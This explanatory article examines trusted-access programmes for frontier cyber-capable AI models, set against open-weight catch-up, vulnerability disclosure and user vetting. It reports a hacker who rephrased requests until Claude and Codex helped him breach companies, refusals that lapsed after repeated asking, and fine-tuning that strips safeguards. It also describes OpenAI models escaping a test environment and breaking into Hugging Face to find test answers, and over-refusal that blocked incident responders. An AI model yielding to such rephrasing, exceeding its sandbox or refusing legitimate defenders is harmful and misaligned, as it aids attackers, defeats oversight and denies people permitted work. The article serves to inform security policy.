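# Trusted access to frontier AI models, and whether open-weight catch-up undermines it

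## Closed models, open weights and the software flaws they can find

Trusted access means giving vetted users an AI model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public does not get. Since early 2026, AI developers have reserved some of their most capable models for such users, chiefly for work in cybersecurity and biology, where the same abilities can protect people or do them serious harm. The developers say they want to let defenders use new capabilities before attackers have them. Other developers publish models that anyone can download and run without supervision, and these follow some months behind. Critics of trusted access argue that this makes the restriction ineffective or pointless. Whether they are right depends on how AI models reach their users and how people find and repair flaws in software.

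### Weights, services and downloads

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its predictions. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

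The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer or a licensed host controls, and users send requests to the model over the internet. Anyone can download, modify and run the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what users gain from this. They can keep their data on their own systems, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing power, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire. Some kinds of safety research also need the weights.

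The frontier is the level of the most capable models that exist at a given date. Developers now hold some models back, so anyone comparing open-weight models with the frontier has to say whether they are counting the unreleased ones.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Several safeguards against harmful use sit outside the model. Filters, often smaller AI models known as classifiers, check requests and draft answers and block the dangerous ones. Monitoring systems search an account's traffic for signs of misuse, and the developer can then ban the account. If a model turns out worse than expected, the developer can withdraw it. These safeguards work only while requests pass through machines the developer controls. A developer can supply a filter along with open weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*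 that anyone who has the model can easily switch it off.

A developer can withdraw a closed model, but once it has released an open-weight model, it can only stop distributing it and cannot recall the existing copies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

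Refusal training works differently because it changes the weights. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets a model with that training. Users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of chosen examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified for this purpose. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make the process burdensome. Sometimes users can get past refusals without fine-tuning. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, it occasionally refused, mostly when asked to work out how a finished program functions, but it answered after the testers repeated the request a few times.

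Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, because a later user must then teach the model from scratch rather than uncover a hidden ability. In experiments that Casper and colleagues review, this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, although one attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because offensive and defensive skills draw on much the same knowledge of code. Researchers don't yet know whether it can remove one and leave the other.

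Users get round closed models' refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to elicit what the model would normally decline to provide. The developer can at least notice a jailbreak, block it and shut out the user, but nobody can do that for a copy of an open-weight model running on a private machine.

### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. An exploit is working code that does so, for instance by giving an intruder control of the machine. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because building a reliable one has usually been harder than finding the flaw. This extra work has always slowed attackers down, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

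Security researchers who find a vulnerability normally tell the software's maintainers privately first, so that a fix exists by the time the public, including attackers, learns of the problem. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-established centre that coordinates such reports, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. "Copy Fail", a flaw in the Linux operating system, did not go smoothly through these phases in the spring of 2026.

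The security company Theori discovered the Copy Fail flaw with an AI-powered scanning tool. As The Record's *Nearly every Linux system built since 2017 vulnerable to ‘Copy Fail’ flaw* explains, the flaw came from three changes to Linux, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each was unremarkable alone, but together they let anyone with a basic account on a computer take full control of it. Theori reported the flaw privately on 23 March, and the Linux developers committed a fix to the main source code on 1 April.

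That did not yet protect anybody much, because most organisations run a distribution of Linux, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distribution's makers had to add the fix to their own updates. Theori made the flaw public on 29 April, and a working exploit came out with it. According to Tom's Hardware's *CISA flags actively exploited Copy Fail Linux kernel flaw enabling root takeover*, the distributions' maintainers indicated that they had received no advance notice. *Security Advisory 2026-005* (2026), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned that no distribution had yet shipped a corrected package and recommended disabling the affected component as a stopgap.

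Updates began to reach users on 30 April. Within days attackers were using the flaw, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave federal agencies until 15 May to deal with it, as CyberInsider reported. By then hundreds of further exploits were in circulation, most of them copies of the original, according to CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. To use Copy Fail, an attacker first needed some access to the machine, through a legitimate account or another flaw.

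Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's maintainers do not know about it, which was true of Copy Fail until 23 March. An N-day is a vulnerability that is publicly known but that some users have not yet patched, and Copy Fail became one on 29 April. The weeks in between are harder to classify. Linux is developed in the open, so the fix was visible from 1 April to anyone who understood what it was for. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. For a federal agency that met its deadline on the last day, the gap was 44 days.

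During a patch gap, attackers can compare the code before and after the fix and work back from the changes to the flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical report from the AI developer Anthropic, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". They consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the only delay between publication and mass attacks is the time it takes to write the exploit. A tool that writes exploits in hours removes most of that delay.

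A flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was fixed more smoothly that same March. It was 17 years old and could give a stranger on the internet complete control of certain file servers. Anthropic's record of the case, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, dates the private report to 19 March and the patch to 25 March. Within a day, the FreeBSD Project announced the flaw publicly in *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), with instructions for installing the fix on every supported version. Each administrator still had to run the update and restart the machine.

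Whoever reports a flaw usually sets a deadline for publishing it, both to put pressure on slow maintainers and because somebody else may find the same flaw. Anthropic's deadline has been 90 days. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens it to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from 1 January 2027, though a patch can bring publication forward. The company generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

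AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws more than the work of checking and fixing them. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software over a year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent as real. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. Human checking limited how quickly flaws could be reported, and maintainers then had to fix them. The 629 patches had been released, but users may not have installed them.

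### One skill, two uses

To find a vulnerability, a person or a model reads the code, guesses where it might fail, and runs the program to test the guess. The steps are the same whether the flaw is then reported to the maintainer or used in an attack. Anthropic did not train its model specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues attribute its abilities to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and they found that the same improvements made it better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

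A developer that permitted the search for flaws but forbade the writing of exploits would hinder defenders, who need exploits to learn which of many reported flaws are urgent. In the FreeBSD case, someone reading only the source code might have supposed that a standard protection against this type of error would stop any attack. Only the attempt to build an exploit revealed that the protection did not cover that piece of code. A request for such an exploit is dual-use because the exploit would help a legitimate user and a malicious one in the same way. The wording of the request may not show which of them is asking.

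### April 2026 and the question it raised

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic 2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues 2026) later confirmed that the model's skill at building exploits was a main reason for the caution. On a set of already patched flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and a developer can benefit from its model seeming dangerous, as the independent programmer Simon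 Willison pointed out on the day of the announcement. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he still judged the caution warranted, partly because maintainers of Linux and of the widely used program curl were already describing a surge of accurate, AI-made bug reports.

Whether a restriction of this kind makes sense depends heavily on two periods. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. AISI put this lag at four to seven months for the open-weight models it tested on hacking tasks in mid-2026. The head start is the time during which vetted defenders have a capability that unrestricted users lack. Objections to trusted access often combine three claims about these periods, and each claim needs its own evidence.

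Restriction is ineffective if people outside the vetted group can get the capability while the restriction is in force. They might steal or borrow a vetted user's access, jailbreak a public model that is nearly as strong, or download an open-weight model that already has the capability. The relevant evidence is about leaks and about what unrestricted models can do on a given date.

A critic can accept that restricting access keeps a capability out of general reach for some months and still argue that restriction is pointless. Defenders may be unable to fix enough flaws, and get the fixes installed, before open-weight models catch up. Or attackers may already have been doing well enough with older tools that the marginal risk of a general release (the harm it would add to what people could already do) was small. Measuring how far open-weight models lag cannot settle this without also measuring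 how defenders used the time.

*Is restriction harmful?* This claim holds that trusted access leaves the world less safe than general release would. Most defenders of computer systems are not partners in any trusted-access programme, so they have to wait for a capability that an attacker who has found another route to it can already use. A programme's restrictions could hold for their full term, and its members could repair a great deal of software, but the programme would still do harm in this sense if the defenders it shut out lost more than its members and their users gained.

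## Why developers vet the user as well as the request

A penetration tester breaks into an organisation's computers with its permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. The tester and a criminal may send an AI model identical dual-use requests. A filter that checks only the text of a request has to either allow both, which helps the criminal, or block both, which denies the tester help with legitimate work.

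A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. Wybitul (2025) gives this example in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* and points out that an attacker can split a plainly harmful request into a series of such ordinary-looking questions. Better protection against jailbreaks would not help, because the attacker doesn't need to trick the model into answering questions it answers for everyone.

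### The trade-off in numbers

Most requests are easier to judge than these, since criminals' wording contains more warning signs on average. A filter can score how suspicious each request looks, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system refuses. The table uses invented figures to show what two thresholds might do on a day when defenders send 10,000 requests for exploits and attackers send 100.

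| Filter setting (illustrative) | Defenders' requests refused | Attackers' requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Strict | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Moving from the lenient to the strict setting stops 60 more of the attackers' requests but also refuses 1,900 more of the defenders', or about 32 for each one stopped. The ratio is high because defenders far outnumber attackers. A more accurate filter would reduce both errors, but only where the two groups' requests differ. When the wording is identical, any setting refuses the same share of defenders as of attackers.

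### Attackers who got through

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS published an unusually full record of the second kind of error. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hacker who took over someone else's server and installed two AI agents on it, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can run commands and write files without a person directing each step. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the hacker's entire working folder and gave it to OALABS. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions, including the hacker's prompts, and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

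The attacker had little skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he often typed only vague instructions and left Claude to work out which services a target exposed, write the exploit code and collect the data. Across all those sessions, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2-Codex flagged one. The difference means little because he did almost everything through Claude.

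The hacker presented his requests as legitimate security work, and when a model objected he usually rephrased and carried on. Most of the objections came late, when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. These requests were no longer really dual-use, because a hired tester has no legitimate reason to sell a client's data. Even so, he eventually got suggestions. The logs do not show whether he earned anything from them.

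One careless hacker's sessions are not enough to estimate the safeguards' error rate. They survived because he left them on a stranger's machine, and people deterred by the safeguards would have left no such record. OALABS also notes that both models were at least a generation behind the frontier. But other hackers have used closed models too. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's Talos intelligence group studied prompt histories that other hackers had accidentally exposed, and found people of all skill levels working mostly with closed models.

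### Defenders who were turned away

OALABS also triggered several Claude policy violations while building a tool to read the hacker's logs. Its researchers oppose stricter refusals because they think the hacker could probably have done the same work with a less restrictive model, such as the Chinese open-weight model Kimi, while legitimate testers would face even more false alarms.

The following month, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, met this problem during a live attack. It found that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems, and its security team wanted a model to reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. That meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that these safeguards "cannot distinguish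 an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on Hugging Face's own machines and finished within hours.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused "a large part" of the work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.2's overall capabilities at about the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was not a frontier model. It was still more useful for this job than the stronger models because it answered requests that they mostly refused.

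People drew different lessons from the episode. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built around open models, told Forlini that defenders cannot have their tools refusing to examine malicious code during an incident. In its own disclosure, the company was milder, saying that the experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models and advising other defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it. Because Hugging Face had such an alternative, the refusals seem to have caused it some inconvenience but little delay, whereas a hospital or a small firm might have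 had nothing to switch to.

SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, had a related problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark on the model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks. Claude's refusals are harder to call mistakes, because a developer would want its model to decline offensive hacking tasks from a stranger, but in this case the requests came from a safety evaluator.

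*CyberDualEval*, a benchmark published in November 2026, measures both sides of the trade-off by counting the share of safe and risky security tasks that models complete successfully. At one threshold setting, the three open-weight models completed the most of both, with 61.9 to 68.2 per cent of the safe tasks and 59.3 to 63.6 per cent of the risky ones, which made them the most useful to both defenders and attackers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of correct compliance, but at another setting it completed more of the safe tasks than DeepSeek's open-weight model, 66.2 per cent against 63.1, because it was so capable when it did comply.

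The timing of a refusal matters too. GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of 246,873 tokens (word fragments) before refusing. A defender refused that late has already paid for a lot of work and may have to start again elsewhere.

### Evidence about the person

In *CyberDualEval*, 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 refusals came from providers' filters or automatic switches to a different model, rather than the models themselves. In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that providers' filters refused more often than the models did in most of the set-ups it tested. Because these filters are separate from the model, a developer can relax one for a particular account and leave it in place for the rest, without training a second model.

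The idea of vetting users predates the models that led developers to adopt it. *Structured access* (2022) distinguished controls built into an AI system from controls built into the procedure for using it. A developer that did not want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet its customers and turn away anyone with that purpose, instead of removing medicine from the training data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggested that users might have to prove, for example, that they were certified cybersecurity experts before using certain capabilities, but described such schemes as still hypothetical. In the review described by *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the developer first decides which uses to permit, then checks who the user is and whether they can be trusted, much as a bank does with its know-your-customer checks.

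Wybitul's scheme is the most detailed of these. Experts sort a model's possible outputs into categories by subject and risk, then decide what proof, if any, a user needs for each category. In his biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. A classifier checks for restricted material while the model is answering. If it finds some and the user lacks the right proof, the system refuses and tells the user what proof is required. In doubtful cases, the system can answer and keep a more detailed record.

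A credential helps because it is evidence that the wording does not contain. If wording and credentials are independent among attackers and among defenders, the odds that a request comes from an attacker are

odds before seeing the request × (how often attackers use this wording ÷ how often defenders do) × (how often attackers hold this credential ÷ how often defenders do).

For identical requests the middle term is 1, so the wording doesn't change the odds. In the earlier example, the overall odds that a request comes from an attacker are 1 to 100. If defenders send 80 per cent of their requests from vetted accounts, and attackers send 10 per cent of theirs from vetted accounts obtained through theft or deception, the odds fall to 1 to 800 among vetted accounts and rise to about 1 to 22 among the others.

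The developer can then use the lenient setting for vetted accounts and the strict one for everybody else. If the filter works equally well in both groups, it refuses 480 of the defenders' requests and answers 16 of the attackers'. Using the strict setting for everyone would refuse 2,000 and answer 10, while using the lenient one would refuse 100 and answer 70. Compared with the strict setting for everyone, vetting therefore avoids most of the refusals to defenders but answers six more of the attackers' requests. The result depends heavily on how well the checks work. If half of the attackers' requests came through vetted accounts, the system would answer 40 of the attackers' requests instead of 16.

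Wybitul argues that where a developer would otherwise refuse a request, vetting the user can only help. A legitimate user who does not want to be checked is no worse off than before, and safety need not suffer if the checks deter nearly all attackers. The argument is sound, but it depends on the checks deterring that many attackers, as the six extra requests in the example show.

Putting checks on material that is now freely available burdens people who previously faced none. Wybitul considers this burden small for pathogen biology. He estimates that a crude system demanding proof for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85 per cent of all queries, but working microbiologists would bear most of the burden. Nobody had tested the scheme when he proposed it.

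### What a credential leaves open

A check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. The OALABS hacker's copy of Claude had belonged to a web developer. Someone broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the whole installation was running on a server the attacker controlled. The hacker's folder also contained other stolen copies. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes a political hacker who attacked multiple victims using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's account. Neither source indicates that the stolen accounts had special access, but an account with fewer restrictions would be more attractive to steal.

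*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends watching for sudden changes in how an account behaves. This might well flag a web developer's account that starts probing strangers' servers, but it would be less effective for a penetration tester's account, because penetration testers routinely probe servers.

The checks also don't stop a real tester with a real employer from turning the model on a company that never hired them. OALABS remarks that often the only difference between an authorised exercise and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report. An authorised exercise has the target's permission, which applies to a particular job rather than a person. To be sure that testing was authorised, a developer would need proof of permission for every target, and a busy testing firm has many. Wybitul puts the cost of simple identity checks at under two dollars per user and values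 them mainly because they deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. Both effects are weaker against someone the police can't reach.

Users with good intentions can also cause harm. The agent that broke into Hugging Face turned out to be a group of models belonging to OpenAI, which would have passed any check of its identity and purpose. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been measuring the models' hacking skills, with refusals reduced and the usual filters off, when they escaped from the test environment and went looking for the answers to the test.

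Vetting also reduces privacy because it ties a person's name to what they ask, which Wybitul acknowledges creates risks of surveillance and leaks. Companies have secrets to protect too. Hugging Face said a second advantage of GLM-5.2 was that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. A vetted account with a closed model might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send those logs to an outside provider. Wybitul adds that a scheme built on professional certificates would exclude researchers in countries that do not issue them, unless the developer also approved some people by hand.

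Vetting also takes time, which is short during an incident. When OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the break-in, Hugging Face had already done much of its analysis with the open-weight model.

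## How trusted-access programmes work

OpenAI's programme, which Hugging Face joined after its break-in, mostly changes how readily a model refuses. Other programmes withhold a model altogether, or give vetted users something the public will get later. These approaches differ in what honest people outside the programme lose and in what an attacker has to do to bypass the restrictions.

### What a developer can hold back

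When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted the whole model to organisations in Project Glasswing, the model's access programme. An attacker with an ordinary account could not try to jailbreak the model without first stealing or borrowing a member's access. But honest outsiders also could not use it for everyday programming, even though Anthropic reported that it had the highest scores of any model on a range of coding tests.

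Anthropic has since moved to offering one underlying model in two versions, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, while only vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology. The public keeps the rest of the model's abilities, but anyone who jailbreaks Fable may gain some of the abilities Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted organisations.

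A developer can also give vetted users access earlier than everyone else. Google gave vetted defenders access first when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026). Early access lasts only until the general release, so its value depends on what the defenders get done before then.

A developer can first limit who uses a class of model, then open it to everyone but limit what they can use it for. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed those users to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Glasswing's members had therefore only gained earlier access to this class of model for general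 work, but they kept an advantage in hacking tasks because they could use Mythos without Fable's blocks.

In August, OpenAI postponed the release of its Astra model, which had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later, it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of the model it already sold (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). It released Astra to the public on 3 September, with safeguards.

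### Joining OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has had two levels since August 2026. Both share the name Daybreak with the company's other cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, including penetration testing and writing exploits.

Individuals can normally apply only for Blue, and they must be adults with a paid account. OpenAI first asks them to register at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key. The key works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot collect anything a thief could use later. The account then stops accepting passwords and codes sent by email or text message. Next, the applicant completes an identity check and chooses which key to use for Daybreak. OpenAI can still reject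 an applicant who has completed every step.

These rules make it much harder to trick people into giving up their accounts. They would do less against an intruder who already has access to the account owner's computer, which is how the hacker in the OALABS logs seems to have got his copy of Claude.

An organisation applies through an administrator, who describes its security work. OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects. Users then switch it on when they need it, and the usual safeguards apply whenever it is off.

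Approved users get fewer refusals for tasks such as assessing reported flaws, taking malware apart and checking that a patch works. When OpenAI described the programme in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026), the safeguards still stopped these users from stealing login details, hiding inside a hacked system, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems.

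OpenAI relies mainly on promises and monitoring to prevent members from testing systems without the owner's consent. Members promise to work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Lying about having permission breaks the rules, but OpenAI can act only if it notices.

### One published flaw, three answers

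In May, OpenAI showed how its access levels differ with requests about a single vulnerability. The flaw was in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and had been public since December 2025. OpenAI compared the ordinary version of GPT-5.5, the same model with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it was offering to a limited group of defenders of critical infrastructure.

The first request was for a working exploit with written instructions. The ordinary version either flagged the conversation as a possible risk or declined, and offered safer help such as a tool for checking whether a website ran an affected version. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

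The next request was to use the exploit against a live website. The Trusted Access version declined and suggested ways for users to check and update their own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the site, tried it on a test server and took control of that server. The request gave the target's address but no evidence that the site's owner had agreed, so at this access level OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the account.

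OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5. Relaxing the filters alone would have left the model's own refusals in place. The model was not meant to be better at hacking than GPT-5.5, as The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* also notes.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much each layer matters by counting how many advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login, each version completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, completed 1.5 per cent with all its safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Security researchers had complained about refusals by its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3 per cent.

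OpenAI designed this test around requests at the risky end, so the figures are weak evidence about the everyday defensive work that Blue is for. But they do suggest that relaxing a filter is not always enough to serve vetted users. It may be enough for an analyst studying malware, but OpenAI needed a second model for penetration testers.

The company has also changed which requests it allows. One example it gave in August was a request for a tool that bypasses the password store on Apple computers and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused the request, and GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take.

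### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

By the end of November 2026, the effect of OpenAI's approval depended on the model as well as the level.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
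| GPT-6.2 Astra | Usual safeguards | Usual safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Under these rules, Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher who cannot apply for Red has to choose between the stronger model with its usual refusals and a weaker one that refuses less. Riley reported in early November that OpenAI was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers, but OpenAI's general rules still limited them at the end of the month.

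The table also shows that OpenAI does not withhold every model it considers dangerous. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in the company's own risk framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it broadly because it judged that better protection against jailbreaks and monitoring would contain the risk. It also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so access varies among public users too.

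OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth special cybersecurity model that year, on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) explains that the company again rated the model Critical and at first limited it to a small group within Daybreak Red, because of concern that misuse could make attacks much more powerful. By default, requests from customers' own programs must come from approved networks, so a stolen key should not work from other networks. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also added identity and account checks, and that the model checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something high-risk.

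Some of the new precautions concern the model's behaviour. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher sets. It then tested the model on difficult assignments in which easily hacked services nearby were off limits. Riley reports that without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber strayed outside its targets in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that OpenAI saw no violations with the instructions. Because the simulation was built around one known incident, it may miss other kinds of failure.

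It is less clear how much capability the public misses by not having GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even where Astra does not refuse. Irregular, an outside AI security laboratory, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, the main advantage for vetted users is that the model refuses fewer of their requests.

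Many defenders have no staff who could use a restricted model. OpenAI tries to reach them through its Daybreak Cyber Partners, security companies that use the models in their services to clients. The partners sometimes get models before other members do. In June, only about 30 of them had an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to CyberMaterial. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for organisations that protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

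### From Glasswing's list to open applications

Anthropic chose the first group of about 50 organisations for Project Glasswing, although open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants, who would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which would have to deal with many of the resulting bug reports.

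On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new group covered sectors poorly represented in the first, including power, water, healthcare and communications. The company believed that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

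Choosing members by how many people depend on their software makes sense when there are few places, because one repair at a major supplier can protect all its customers. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members.

The Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had promised when it launched Glasswing, takes applications instead. An early version was free and offered one level of reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that access to Mythos-class models would follow. On 6 October it reorganised the programme into three levels, all including Mythos models, and said it would move Glasswing's members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification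 Program* gives the conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users allowed | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
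| Security required of organisations | Login with more than one proof of identity; access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company devices, network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they also need evidence that they do offensive testing. An established firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work, such as a client's reference.

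An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This comes closer than a professional certificate to showing that a test is permitted, which vetting an individual does poorly. But the organisation makes only a general declaration when it applies, and Anthropic does not ask to see the approval for every later test.

The company reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government, though most organisations that defend critical infrastructure do not need this level. At every level, the company prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Vetted users may still get some mistaken refusals, which the company says it is working to reduce. Approval covers only cybersecurity, and life sciences researchers apply to a separate programme.

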